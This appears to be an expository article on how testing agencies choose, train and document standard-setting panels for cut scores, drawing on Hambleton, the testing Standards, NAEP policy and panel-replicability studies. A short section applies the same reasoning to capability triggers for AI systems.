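# Procedural Evidence for Cut Scores: Panel Selection, Training and Documentation

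## Cut scores, judging panels and the published criteria for a sound procedure

A cut score is the point on a test's score scale at which a decision changes. A candidate who misses it by one mark does not get the diploma or the licence to practise medicine. Some tests have several cut scores. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which surveys what American schoolchildren know, uses three to sort pupils into four groups (Below Basic, Basic, Proficient and Advanced).

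A cut score cannot be calculated from test results alone. Agencies that need one usually convene a panel of people who know the subject or the candidates, ask them for structured judgments, and convert the answers into a number. This is called standard setting. ETS, the American testing organisation, describes it as a variety of "systematic, judgment-based processes" for identifying the minimum score that separates one level of performance from another.

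Since a cut score rests on judgment, anyone who fails by a mark has reason to ask who the judges were, what the organisers told them and whether the meeting went as planned. An agency can respond with procedural evidence, which is evidence that it chose the panel well, trained it, ran the process properly and kept a full record. Measurement specialists have published several lists of what that evidence should contain, and the lists largely overlap.

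### The terms

Writers on standard setting use their terms loosely. In 1994, the measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed separating the performance standard from the cut score, which testers had conflated. *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards* (Cizek, Bunch and Koons, 2004), a teaching text for the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), repeats his proposal. The performance standard is "the minimally adequate level of performance for some purpose", which someone has to describe in words. The cut score is the corresponding point on the score scale. For a nurse, the performance standard might be "can calculate a safe dose without help" and the cut score 31 marks out of 40.

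Hambleton, in *Setting Performance Standards on Educational Assessments and Criteria for Evaluating the Process*, found the distinction helpful for planning validity research but kept the more common usage, in which "performance standard" means the point on the scale. The phrase has that meaning in Hambleton's lists. Many people, especially policymakers, also confuse performance standards with content standards, which set out what examinees should know rather than how well they should know it.

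The organisers appoint panelists and calculate the cut score from their judgments. In many methods, panelists imagine a borderline examinee, a test taker who only just meets the performance standard. This idea goes back at least to Nedelsky's 1954 method, in which judges considered which options in a multiple-choice item an "F/D student" would recognise as wrong. An F/D student was someone on the line between failing and barely passing a course.

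A panel normally recommends a cut score, and the adopting body, which may be a state board of education, a medical board or a company, makes the final decision. Cizek and colleagues point out that panels therefore rarely set standards in the literal sense, since the adopting body has the authority to implement, adjust or reject the recommendation. Hambleton thinks panelists must know this before they begin.

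### A small example

William Angoff described the Angoff method in 1971, and it has been popular for multiple-choice tests ever since. For each item, each panelist estimates the probability that a borderline examinee would answer correctly. The task is easier if the panelist pictures a hundred such examinees and estimates how many would get the item right. The sum of a panelist's probabilities is the score that panelist expects a borderline examinee to earn. The average of these sums across the panel is the recommended cut score.

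Suppose three panelists rate a test of five items:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panelist A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Panelist B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Panelist C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The recommended cut score is (3.0 + 2.5 + 3.5) / 3 = 3.0 out of 5. An examinee with three right answers passes.

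All the contestable choices here were made before the arithmetic. Panelist C expects the borderline examinee to answer one more item correctly than Panelist B does. If the organisers had replaced C with someone who judged as B does, the sums would have been 3.0, 2.5 and 2.5, and the average 2.67. Scores on a five-item test are whole numbers, so someone would have had to decide whether to require two right answers or three. A rounding rule for that decision is more credible if the organisers wrote it before seeing who would fail.

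The three sums have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the standard error of their average is about 0.29 (0.5 divided by the square root of 3). After the panelists discuss their ratings, B moves up to 2.8, C comes down to 3.2, and A stays the same. The cut score is still 3.0, but the standard deviation has dropped to 0.2. According to Hambleton, discussion commonly narrows the spread among panelists and often leaves the cut score about where it was. The panel now looks more precise, but whether it is depends on what happened during the discussion, which can't be determined from the ratings alone.

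### Eleven steps

Hambleton divides standard setting into eleven steps. The agency (1) chooses a large panel that represents the people with a stake in the decision, (2) selects a method and prepares the training materials and agenda, and (3) writes descriptions of the performance categories. It then (4) trains the panelists, with practice in rating, and (5) collects their first ratings. The panel (6) discusses those ratings alongside data on how examinees performed and (7) rates again. Staff (8) compile the ratings into cut scores and (9) present the consequences, such as the passing rate. The panel (10) revises its work if needed, settles on a recommendation and evaluates the process. Finally, the agency (11) compiles the validity evidence and technical documentation.

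A round is a complete set of judgments, such as the one at step 5 or step 7. The figures at step 9 are impact data, which show what would follow from a proposed cut score. Specialists disagree about whether to include discussion and impact data. Some would drop the discussion and spend the time rating more examinee work, because they think talk mostly produces consensus. Many policymakers think that a panel should work without knowing the consequences and leave those to the board. The ten-step version that Cizek and colleagues adapt from an earlier text by Hambleton has no separate step for impact data.

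### Why the procedure carries so much weight

Standard setters cannot check a cut score against a better measurement, because they have no independent quantity to measure. An older view treated the panel as estimating a parameter, a true cut score somewhere on the scale. *Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025), another NCME module, counters that view by quoting Richard Jaeger, who wrote in 1989 that no right answer exists except, perhaps, "in the minds of those providing judgment". By 2000, when Hambleton wrote, the field widely accepted that there are "no true performance standards waiting to be discovered". Cizek and colleagues call it a widely accepted tenet of measurement theory that panels do not search for a boundary that already exists. Panels translate a policy decision into a location on a scale, and the translation creates the categories.

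Anyone would reject a licensing cut score that passed people who could not read a dosage label. But within the range that reasonable people would accept, an agency cannot defend 31 over 33 by pointing to a true value, and can only explain how it arrived at 31.

In 1993, Gregory Cizek defined standard setting as "the proper following of a prescribed, rational system of rules ..." that ends by assigning a number to distinguish two or more states or degrees of performance. He modelled the definition on due process, the legal principle that a state may take away someone's liberty or property only through fair and regular steps, such as notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. "Prescribed" means that the rules exist before the panel meets. "Rational" means that the rules have an intelligible connection to the purpose of the test, so drawing lots by a published rule would not count. "Proper"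 refers to what people did on the day, rather than what was planned.

The analogy is good but imperfect. A criminal court follows due process partly to establish whether the defendant committed the crime, and new evidence can later prove the court wrong. There is no such fact behind a cut score, so procedure matters more here than in court, but the most obvious way of discovering that a procedure has failed is also missing.

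Kane's work divides the evidence for a cut score into three kinds. Procedural evidence shows that the cut score came from a suitable process that was carried out as planned and recorded. Internal evidence comes from the judgments themselves. In the example, it would include the gap between B's 2.5 and C's 3.5, and whether each panelist gave lower probabilities to items that examinees find harder. External evidence comes from outside the process, such as the cut score that another method yields or how people just above the cut score later perform at work.

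Hambleton calls external evidence hard to collect but very compelling. The boundary between external and internal evidence is not perfectly sharp. Hambleton classifies agreement between subpanels as internal and agreement between parallel panels as external, although both help show whether other judges would have reached the same cut score.

Internal and external evidence both depend on procedural evidence. Agreement among panelists is weak evidence if the facilitator announced a preferred answer, and only the record of the meeting can rule that out. A second method usually requires a second set of judgments, so when two methods disagree, a reviewer has to check how the agency ran each one before deciding which to trust. But procedural evidence is not sufficient, because a panel can follow every rule and still recommend a cut score that nobody should adopt.

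### Hambleton's twenty questions

The best-known checklist is the twenty questions at the end of Hambleton's chapter. Agencies can use them to plan a study and reviewers to judge a finished one.

Four of the questions concern the panel. Did the agency consider which groups the panel should represent, and in what proportions (question 1)? Was the panel large enough and representative enough (2)? Did results from two panels, or from independent subpanels within one, show that the cut score would be similar with other judges (3)? Did the agency collect the panelists' qualifications and other relevant data (8)? Hambleton says outright that question 1 has no correct answer and that what matters is giving it serious attention. This is a low bar, because an agency with an oddly composed panel meets it by having a written rationale, although the panel may still fail question 2.

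On preparation, Hambleton asks whether the agency gave the study enough resources (4), whether it tried out the method beforehand and revised it (5), and whether the method suited the test and the report described it in detail (6). Field tests catch simple practical problems. In one of Hambleton's, panelists could not read the photocopies of examinees' work and lacked the desk space to sort them. As a rule of thumb, the description should be detailed enough for somebody else to replicate the study. Naming the method as "Angoff" is not enough, because agencies have applied the name to many variants.

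A further group of questions covers what the panelists understood. Did the organisers explain the purpose of the test and the use of its scores, and show panelists the test and how it is scored (7)? Did panelists sit at least part of the test themselves (9)? Did they receive suitable training, with a practice exercise (10)? Were the descriptions of the performance categories clear enough for panelists to use (11)? Question 7 is more important than it may look, because the purpose of a test can affect where panelists set the cut score. If a low score leads to extra help, panelists may reasonably set the cut score high so that more pupils get it. If the same test decides who receives a high school diploma, they may set it quite differently. A panel that misunderstands the purpose can therefore set a cut score that doesn't suit it, even if every later step is carried out correctly.

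Four more criteria cover how the meeting was run: whether feedback between rounds was clear and useful and facilitators drew out discussion without biasing it (12); whether the process ran efficiently, with usable forms and qualified facilitators (13); whether panelists could check their ratings against examinee performance data, and how they used those data (14); and whether they saw impact data, with instructions for using them (15). Hambleton warns that a facilitator "can have immense control over the final performance standards" and that researchers have studied the role too little. When panelists' ratings correlate very highly with the actual difficulty of the items, reviewers often conclude that the panelists merely followed the statistics.

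The last five questions cover the result and the record: whether the agency clearly described an appropriate way of getting from ratings to final cut scores (16), whether the panelists evaluated the process (17), whether the agency compiled validity evidence (18), whether it documented the whole process from the first discussion of the panel onwards (19), and whether it took effective steps to communicate the result (20). Question 18 brings in Kane's three kinds of evidence. Apart from questions 3 and 18, nearly all the questions are procedural.

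Hambleton does not weight the questions in the checklist or set a minimum number of satisfactory answers for a study to pass. A reviewer who finds sixteen satisfactory answers and four poor ones therefore has to judge how much the four matter.

### Five criteria in the field's handbook

"Setting Performance Standards" (Hambleton and Pitoniak, 2006), a chapter in the fourth edition of the field's standard handbook, *Educational Measurement*, sorts procedural evidence under five headings. Explicitness is whether the agency stated its purposes and procedures clearly in advance. Practicability is whether people could carry out the procedure without undue difficulty and whether outsiders could follow it. Implementation covers selecting and training panelists, defining the performance standard and collecting the ratings. Panelist feedback is what panelists report about their confidence in the process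 and the cut score, not the feedback that organisers give them between rounds. Documentation is the written record of the study.

The five headings are easier to remember than twenty questions, and "explicitness" makes clear that the rules should exist before the ratings, which the questions leave mostly implicit. The drawback is that "implementation" covers so much that an agency could report meeting that criterion after recruiting a good panel and training it badly.

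### The *Standards*

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* are a joint work of the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association (APA) and NCME. The current edition dates from 2014. Its most demanding provision on panels is in the chapter on validity, so it applies to all expert judges, not only those who set cut scores.

Standard 1.9, in the opening chapter, *Validity*, applies when a validation rests partly on expert opinion. It requires a full description of how the developer selected the experts and elicited their judgments. The developer should present the experts' qualifications and experience, describe any training and instructions, say whether they decided independently, and report how closely they agreed. If they interacted, the report should set out "the procedures through which they may have influenced one another".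 The official comment lists setting cut scores as one of the cases the standard covers. Under the comment, developers should also justify the type of expert they chose and state whether they measured agreement before or after a consensus discussion.

According to the comment, experts may properly work together towards consensus, but "it would not then be appropriate to treat their respective judgments as ...". In the five-item example, B, A and C stood at 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2 after the discussion. The usual formula would give these figures a standard error of about 0.12 instead of 0.29, but part of that apparent gain in precision would come from the discussion. Standard 1.9 requires the report to contain enough information for a reader to notice this.

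The 1999 edition had the same provision as Standard 1.7, and the wording that Cizek and colleagues quote from it is nearly identical to the 2014 text. The standards specifically on cut scores changed only slightly more. Under Standard 5.21, reproduced in the course notes *Norms and Standardized Scores*, anyone who uses a cut score to interpret scores should clearly document why and how they set it. Its 1999 predecessor, 4.19, differs in word order. Standard 5.22 carries forward 4.21, which dealt with cut scores based on direct judgments of items or performances. The process for setting these should let judges "bring their knowledge and experience to bear in a reasonable way". The phrase is vague, but a method that asks panelists for estimates they have no basis for making would violate it, however well the agency documented the exercise.

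One change alters the meaning. In 1999, Standard 4.20 required that, when feasible, cut scores separating categories with distinct meanings be "established on the basis of sound empirical data" relating test performance to relevant criteria. Its 2014 version, Standard 5.23, applies "when feasible and appropriate" and requires only that the data inform the cut score. The new wording relies less on outside evidence to set the cut score. This fits the view that a cut score is ultimately a decision, and it means that more of the justification must come from the procedure.

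Standard 14.17 of the 1999 edition also said that the passing level on a credentialing test should depend on what the occupation requires, and that nobody should adjust it to regulate how many people pass. Hambleton gives a school example of such an adjustment, in which an education department might want lower cut scores so that the number of children needing special services fits its budget. The department would not breach the standard, which covers licences and certificates, but a reader of the record would still want to know that the budget was the reason.

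The table compares the three texts. Numbers in brackets are from the 1999 edition, and a dash means that the five procedural headings, or the four 2014 standards just described, contain no direct match.

| What the criterion concerns | Hambleton: question | Hambleton and Pitoniak: heading | *Standards*, 2014 (1999) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and rationale | 7 | Explicitness | 5.21 (4.19) |
| Choice and qualifications of panelists | 1, 2, 8 | Implementation | 1.9 (1.7) |
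| Resources, field test, smooth running | 4, 5, 13 | Practicability | – |
| A method that suits the test and the judges | 6 | Practicability | 5.22 (4.21) |
| Descriptions of the performance categories | 11 | Implementation | – |
| Training and instructions | 9, 10 | Implementation | 1.9 (1.7) |
| Discussion and influence among panelists | 12 | Implementation | 1.9 (1.7) |
| Agreement among judges or panels | 3 | – | 1.9 (1.7) |
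| Performance data and impact data shown to the panel | 14, 15 | – | – |
| Calculation of the final cut score | 16 | Practicability | 5.21 (4.19) |
| Panelists' evaluation of the process | 17 | Panelist feedback | – |
| Relation to outside criteria | 18 | – | 5.23 (4.20) |
| Written record | 19 | Documentation | 1.9, 5.21 (1.7, 4.19) |
| Communication of the result | 20 | Documentation | – |

An agency that followed only the four standards could skip the field test and never ask its panelists what they thought. The twenty questions cover both steps, but an agency that followed only those questions might not record which ratings panelists made before hearing one another. Standard 1.9 makes that record hard to omit.

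Firm numbers are scarce throughout. Hambleton mentions that state assessments often put 15 to 20 people on a panel and that training commonly takes at least a day, but these are observations about practice, and none of the questions depends on them. The 1999 edition called for a group of judges large and representative enough to give reasonable assurance that repeating the process would not greatly change the results. This is a sensible test, but an agency can apply it only after it has some data on how much its panelists differ.

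### What force these texts have

Hambleton's questions and the handbook's headings are expert advice and are not binding. The *Standards* carry more authority because three associations, AERA, APA and NCME, produced them jointly. On their *Open Access files* page, the associations describe the *Standards* as "the gold standard in guidance on testing" in the United States and many other places. The *Standards* are still guidance, worded with "should", and become an obligation only when a law, contract or regulator adopts them.

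The validity chapter leaves much to professional judgment. Higher stakes may call for higher standards of evidence, and testers may have to manage with less where data are expensive to collect. The chapter also gives test users, not only developers, the ultimate responsibility for evaluating the evidence. Hambleton warns that following the eleven steps and answering the twenty questions well "will not keep an agency out of court", and claims only that they make a defensible result considerably more likely.

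The associations are now revising the *Standards*. In February 2024 AERA announced that Ye Tong and Andres De Los Reyes would co-chair the revision, which will have several stages, and in June it published *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024). In *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, Zahner, Steedle and colleagues report that respondents wanted, among other things, standards for technology-based testing and some treatment of AI, machine learning and automation.

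At their annual meetings in April 2026, AERA and NCME held three joint sessions on the revision of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing. They devoted the second to the "operations" chapters, which include the standards on cut scores in the 2014 edition. The committee presented major proposed changes and was still inviting comments. The 2014 wording is therefore still current, but an agency designing a procedure now should expect to check that procedure against new wording later.

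Oxford University Press published the handbook's new edition, Cook and Pitoniak's *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition*, in 2026 with open access. The contents list in NCME's *Educational Measurement, Fifth Edition* credits the chapter on standard setting to Steve Ferrara, Susan Davis-Becker, Priya Kannan and Katherine Reynolds. The 2006 chapter was called "Setting Performance Standards". The new one is called "Standard Setting: A Cognitive and Social Model", which emphasizes how panelists think and interact.

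### Triggers for AI systems

A capability trigger is a stated level of AI capability at which a developer or regulator must take a stated action, such as tightening the security around a model. When a test score is used to measure that capability, the trigger needs a cut score.

Suppose a developer tests its models on fifty laboratory-planning tasks and has promised extra safeguards for any model that could give real help to a novice. "Real help to a novice" is the performance standard. The tasks alone can't determine whether that standard corresponds to twenty successes or thirty-five, so people have to judge, which raises the same questions that a licensing board faces. Who are these people, and who chose them? Do they share a description of a model that only just meets the standard? Did they see the scores of the company's current models before or after they gave their ratings?

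As with the diploma, the right cut score depends on its purpose. A trigger that only starts a closer investigation can be set lower than one that stops a release, because many false alarms are acceptable. The AI case looks harder in two respects. Teachers on a school panel have met hundreds of pupils near the cut score, whereas a panelist judging AI systems may never have worked with a borderline model. The body that adopts the trigger may also be the company whose product it would hold back.

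## Choosing the panel: who sits on it, how many, and how they are recruited

An agency makes most of its decisions about a panel before it approaches anyone. It names the groups with a stake in the test, decides what share of the panel each group should fill, and sets the qualifications members need. It then builds a list of eligible people, invites some of them, replaces those who decline, and records who attended.

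### Groups and shares

Hambleton would start with people who have a stake in the decisions the test informs. For many state tests, these are teachers, curriculum specialists and school administrators. States sometimes add members of the public when students must pass the test to graduate from high school.

No formula gives the right share of places for each group, so Hambleton asks for a rationale rather than a particular composition. Suppose a nursing board gives ten of eighteen places to ward nurses, because they work beside new nurses every day, and four each to nurse educators and hospital pharmacists. Someone who thinks pharmacists deserve more places can challenge that reasoning. If the board recorded only the panelists' names, there would be no stated reasoning for a critic to challenge or for the board to defend.

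An agency can base its rationale for the panel's makeup on the claim it wants to make with the scores. In January 2018 eight standard-setting specialists, including Hambleton, met to advise the National Assessment Governing Board, which oversees NAEP. The minutes, included in the March papers of the Board's *Committee on Standards, Design and Methodology* (2018), record their advice that the panel should include people from colleges if the achievement levels are supposed to show readiness for college. The specialists also discussed seeking out teachers of pupils with disabilities, teachers of pupils still learning English, teachers who know the grade above the one tested, and people from schools with low, average and high results.

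Such lists soon produce more combinations of characteristics than a panel has members. NAEP's 1995 policy called for members from five regions (counting the territories as one) and three types of community, which makes fifteen combinations before ethnicity or gender is included. With twenty places, an agency can balance each characteristic across the whole panel but cannot fill every combination.

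### The ability to judge

The aim of representing the people affected by a cut score can conflict with the aim of choosing panelists who are able to make the judgment. A parent has an interest in a school test but may have no idea how often a borderline pupil would get a particular fractions item right. Experienced teachers have more knowledge to base that estimate on, but a panel of only teachers leaves out everyone else affected by the result.

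The usual reference on this is a 2001 book chapter by Mark Raymond and Jerry Reid on selecting and training panelists. They proposed that suitable panelists know the subject, know the examinees, can estimate item difficulty, know the conditions in which the examinees learned, and appreciate the consequences of the cut score. Their sixth quality is that the panel represents all the relevant interests, which no individual can do.

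In training, an organiser can explain the consequences of a cut score in an hour and give panelists practice at estimating difficulty, but cannot give them years of contact with examinees. An agency therefore has to recruit people who already have that experience.

One way to reconcile the two aims is to set a minimum level of expertise and then balance the panel among the people who meet it. Morgan (2010), in *Best Practices for Setting Placement Cut Scores in Postsecondary Education*, recommends this approach to colleges that use tests to place new students in courses. Everyone on the panel should know the subject, and most should be teaching it at the colleges that will use the cut score. Within that pool, the college should look for both long-serving and recent staff, a range of backgrounds, and people from every campus. Local employers or school representatives may join where the college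 needs their support, but usually only one or two. This protects the quality of the judgments, but anyone affected by the test who lacks the expertise has to rely on others to represent them.

### Public members on NAEP panels

NAEP's governing board took the public's claim to a place on the panel more seriously than most testing bodies did. Its 1995 policy gave about two-thirds of each panel to teachers and other educators and one-third to the public, including employers, parents and scholars. The board wrote that deciding what pupils should know was "simply too important a decision to seek involvement from professionals alone".

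The same policy required every panelist to have expertise in the subject and in teaching pupils of that grade, as well as a general knowledge of assessment. Few parents or employers could meet all of these requirements, so the organisers chose public members who worked in the field. Panels typically consisted of 55 per cent teachers, 15 per cent other educators and 30 per cent professionals in the subject. The panel for the 2017 fourth-grade writing test, for example, included authors and editors of children's books. *Mathematics Achievement Levels*, an official account of the 1992 panels, gives the same percentages but describes the 30 per cent as members of the general public, so the percentages alone do not show what kind of people sat on a panel.

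Some of the specialists who met in 2018 wanted to drop public members or keep only one or two. In their experience, lay panelists often lacked the knowledge to contribute, and teachers had to spend time educating them. One specialist disagreed, arguing that true lay members can make the result more credible and that an agency may struggle to explain a cut score to the public if no member of the public helped set it.

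The Board's committee then discussed the question, as recorded in the May papers, also titled *Committee on Standards, Design and Methodology* (National Assessment Governing Board, 2018). Some members doubted that non-educators could make informed judgments about the skills a subject requires. Others pointed out that the public already had seats on the Board, which makes the final decision. Members also saw a risk in reducing, or appearing to reduce, public participation in a test known as the Nation's Report Card.

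The argument about seats on the Board is a good one on values, because Board members can decide that a recommended cut score is too demanding for children. But they do not attend the item-by-item discussion, so they cannot question a panel's shared assumptions while the panel is still forming its view.

The National Assessment Governing Board settled the matter in November 2018 with a new policy, *Developing Student Achievement Levels for the National Assessment of Educational Progress* (2018), which dropped the fixed percentages. Teachers must now form a majority, other educators may number at most half as many as the teachers, and the remaining places go to members of the public "with relevant educational background and experience". A panel of thirty could therefore have nineteen teachers, nine other educators and two public members, or sixteen teachers, two other educators and twelve public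 members. The public's actual share can be found only in each panel's record.

### From a list of names to a panel

Hambleton gives three examples of bad reasons for choosing panelists: they live near the meeting site, they demanded a place, or the coordinator happens to know them. All three are tempting because they fill seats quickly. To avoid them, an agency needs a list of candidates much longer than the panel and a rule for choosing from it.

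NAEP's contractors seek nominations from a wide range of people and organisations, then rank the nominees by their qualifications and by what they would add to the panel's balance. The 2018 policy lists the groups to approach, including state and local educators, business representatives and professional associations in the subject. Nomination reaches people the contractor has never met, but favours those already known to an association or a school district. Morgan advises setting recruitment targets for each type of panelist, so that the organisers can see early which groups they are failing to reach.

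Before sending invitations, the agency should decide which conflicts of interest rule someone out. Hambleton wants stakeholders on the panel, but some of the 2018 specialists said that people with a stake in where the cut score falls should not serve. Taken literally, these positions conflict, because almost every teacher has some interest in the results. A workable rule is to allow members of affected groups but exclude anyone who would gain personally from a particular cut score. A mathematics teacher could then serve on a panel for a mathematics test, but the owner of a company that tutors pupils who fail it should not. For the many cases in between, such as a head teacher whose school will be ranked by its pass rate, the agency can ask for a written declaration and keep it on file.

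Some states reduce the problem by using two panels. A panel of subject experts recommends a cut score, and a second panel, with some of the same members and perhaps some non-educators, reviews it. In NAEP, the Board already does this review.

Other conflicts arise from power relationships. Morgan would keep the adopting body out of the session, because its presence could inhibit panelists, and wants a facilitator with no direct stake in the outcome. No panelist should report to the facilitator at work, since a junior lecturer may not want to contradict the head of department. For a similar reason, the 2018 specialists suggested choosing teachers from different schools who do not know one another.

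Some of the people invited will refuse or fail to turn up. In *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests*, Ho, Abu Kassim and colleagues (2025) recruited judges for a final-year examination at a Malaysian dental school, where the faculty nominated lecturers from each discipline. The researchers aimed for sixteen judges, to allow for a dropout rate of 20 per cent. Fourteen agreed and twelve came. On a panel this small, losing one or two people can remove a whole discipline. An agency should therefore have a reserve for each group, so that it can replace a pharmacist with another pharmacist, because taking whoever is free would turn a planned panel into a convenience panel.

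Self-selection is harder to correct. Suppose half of all eligible judges would set a cut score of 60 and half would set 70, for an average of 65. If 40 per cent of the stricter judges accept the invitation but only 20 per cent of the more lenient ones do, two-thirds of the panel will be strict and its average will be about 66.7. Inviting more people would not help, because a larger panel recruited the same way would have the same bias. Agencies can make acceptance less dependent on enthusiasm by paying for time and travel and choosing convenient dates. Ho and colleagues held their workshop in the semester break and assured the lecturers that nobody would assess their competence.

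The final record should describe the panelists and show how many people the agency considered, invited and lost at each stage, broken down by group, with any reasons people gave for dropping out. Morgan asks for a detailed account of the panelists' gender, ethnicity, experience and, where relevant, location. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* is a good example of how to state the selection criteria. Its ten judges came from a pool of science lecturers who knew the curriculum, the students and the assessment system and had taught the course for at least two years. Four taught biochemistry, two pharmacology, two biomedical sciences, and two molecular and cell biology. Readers can compare biochemistry's share of the panel, which was twice that of any other subject, with the content of the examination.

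### How many panelists

State assessments commonly use 15 to 20 panelists. According to Hambleton, this is to provide enough diversity and a stable cut score. Later accounts of Raymond and Reid's chapter give their recommendation as 10 to 15, or as 12 to 15 for each subject and grade in the minutes of the 2018 specialists' meeting. Morgan suggests at least 10 panelists and at most about 25, because in a larger group not everyone could take part in the discussion. NAEP has generally used 30 to 33 people for an operational panel, seated at tables of five or six. Most of the 2018 specialists thought that a panel meeting could handle at most 30 people, and only if they were split into two groups of 15.

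The standard error formula from the five-item example, s divided by the square root of n, also helps with planning. If the standard deviation of panelists' individual cut scores (s) is 6 points, the results are:

| Panelists (n) | Standard error in points |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 |
| 15 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 0.9 |

A standard deviation of six points among panelists' cut scores is realistic. In *Standard setting in Australian medical schools* (2018), 28 panel members from four schools set cut scores that averaged 55.4, with a standard deviation of 7.3. With a standard deviation of six, going from 10 panelists to 20 lowers the standard error of the mean cut score by nearly 0.6 of a point, and adding another 20 lowers it by only about 0.4.

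NAEP's 1995 policy set a rule of thumb that the standard error of the cut score should not exceed the combined error from measuring the pupils and from testing only a sample of them. Once a panel is large enough to meet that limit, an agency would gain little by adding panelists, because the other errors would remain.

The formula assumes that panelists judge independently and that the agency drew them at random from a defined population. Real panels rarely meet either condition, because panelists talk to one another and are volunteers from a list of nominees. For a licensing test, the agency could at least define the population, perhaps as all nurses who supervise new colleagues, but a developer that wanted a panel for an AI trigger might struggle to define one. The figures in the table are therefore best read as the smallest error an agency could expect.

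Researchers have also used simulation to estimate how many judges a panel needs. *Insights into the Angoff method* (2016) reports on 4,900 simulated panels whose judges varied in stringency, accuracy and influence over others. The results suggest a minimum of 15 judges for a multiple-choice test of 80 items or more. For practical examinations, which have fewer items, they suggest at least 20 judges for 15 items and about 30 for 10. *Equal Z standard-setting method to estimate the minimum number of panelists* (2022) reports a simulation of a different method, in which increasing the panel beyond 10 judges made no significant difference to the cut score.

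To measure accuracy, the 2016 simulation had to give each test a true cut score and record how far the panels landed from it. Actual tests have no such value, so these numbers show how many judges it takes to average out random differences, not whether fifteen people can represent a profession. Agreement among the simulated judges accounted for only 5.1 per cent of the variation in how close panels came to the true value, so an agency should not assume that a panel whose judges agree is accurate.

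### Would another panel have said the same?

The spread of judgments within one panel cannot show whether a second panel, chosen the same way, would set a similar cut score. Panelists in the same room have the same facilitator, hear the same explanations and are influenced by the same persuasive speakers, all of which can shift their judgments in the same direction.

Clauser, Margolis and Clauser (2014), in *An Examination of the Replicability of Angoff Standard Setting Results*, collected data from six standard-setting exercises, each with three panels. Differences between panels made up a large part of the total error in four of the six, though in some exercises the choice of panel hardly mattered. They conclude that the variability within a single panel is only a lower bound on the variability an agency would see if it repeated the exercise.

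Suppose that whole panels differ from one another with a standard deviation of 3 points, beyond the differences between individuals. The variance of one panel's cut score is then 3² + s²/n. With s = 6, the standard error is about 3.3 points for a panel of 20 and 3.1 for a panel of 40, so doubling the panel barely reduces it. If the agency instead splits the forty people into two separate panels of 20 and averages the results, the standard error falls to about 2.3. The agency also learns how much the two panels' cut scores differ, which it could not learn from a single panel.

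Two separate meetings are ideal but expensive. Agencies more often introduce and train all the panelists together, and then split them up. A cheaper version randomly divides one panel of ordinary size into subpanels and averages their cut scores, although each subpanel is then smaller than an agency would normally accept. Random division works better with some control over the mix of judges. In *Standard setting anchor statements* (2021), the researchers first sorted fifteen judges by discipline and by experience of the Angoff method, and then randomly assigned them to groups of seven and eight. This prevents all the experienced judges from ending up in one group by chance.

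The independence of the groups depends on what they share. NAEP has divided its panelists into two groups that worked in the same room with the same facilitators. The 2018 specialists noted that this leaves no way to estimate the true standard error, because a facilitator who nudges one group upwards may do the same to the other. If the groups had separate rooms and facilitators, a facilitator's effect would appear as a difference between them. The specialists did not agree on which arrangement to prefer, since sharing facilitators gives both groups the same guidance. An agency that shares facilitators should not describe the two results as independent.

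A replicate panel can also come from another institution. *Consistency between inter-institutional panels using a three-level Angoff-standard setting in licensure tests* (2024) used 267 items from three Swedish examinations for foreign-trained dentists. A regular panel had already rated the items, and the researchers recruited a second panel from a dental school in another region to rate the same ones. This is a tougher check than splitting one panel, because colleagues at one school may share assumptions that neither half would question.

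In the Malaysian dental study, two closely matched panels set very different passing scores. Ho and colleagues divided twelve judges into two groups of six, matched for gender, ethnicity, experience, discipline and academic rank. Both groups used the modified Angoff method on the same 20 multiple-choice questions, with three rounds of ratings and feedback between them. The median passing score was 49.75 per cent in one group and 66.12 per cent in the other, a gap of more than three questions. Within each group, the middle half of the judges fell inside a range of 3.3 points, so either panel would have looked precise on its own. On the ten short-answer questions, the medians were 51.75 and 58.00, and the difference was not statistically significant.

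Each group had its own moderator, so the study cannot separate the judges' effect from the moderator's. All twelve judges were also new to standard setting. Panels sometimes agree more closely. Ho and colleagues describe 1992 work in which John Norcini and Judy Shea found high consistency among four panels that set passing scores for two medical examinations. An agency cannot tell in advance whether its panels will agree, which is the best argument for paying for the second one.

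### Does the type of panelist matter?

If two matched panels can differ by 16 points, a difference between specialists and generalists is hard to detect without large groups or several panels of each kind. The studies so far are small. Dwyer, Wright and colleagues (2016), in *How to set the bar in competency-based medical education*, compared three kinds of judge for a six-station practical examination in sports medicine for trainee surgeons. Six sports surgeons, six other orthopaedic surgeons and six newly qualified surgeons on fellowships decided whether a borderline trainee would succeed at each item on each station's checklist.

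For senior trainees, the sports surgeons set a pass mark of 53 per cent, the fellows 54 and the non-specialist surgeons 65. The researchers found no significant difference and concluded that a judge's subspecialty does not significantly change the pass mark, but six judges per group are too few to establish that. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the non-specialists ran from 50 to 80 per cent, and a real gap of 12 points would matter a great deal to a trainee near the pass mark. For junior trainees the three marks were much closer, at 37, 38 and 33 per cent. The researchers had worried that the specialists, who helped to write the examination, would be too strict, but the non-specialists set the highest mark for senior trainees.

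The Australian data contain a similar hint. Among the 28 panel members, those who knew the curriculum well or were closely involved in it set lower median cut scores than the rest (p = 0.044). The comparison group was small, though, and another statistical test on the same data found no significant difference. The researchers also compared clinicians with scientists and novices with experienced judges, and found no significant differences. With three independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14 per cent.

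Specialists are not always more lenient than other panelists, even when they are close to the teaching. *Possibility of using the yes/no Angoff method as a substitute* (2022), a study of the Korean medical licensing examination, found that internal medicine specialists expected more correct answers than other specialists did under several versions of the method. In the 2016 simulation, panels of mixed expertise came closer to the target than panels of only experts or only non-experts. This supports mixing the panel, since nobody can say beforehand which group will be too strict.

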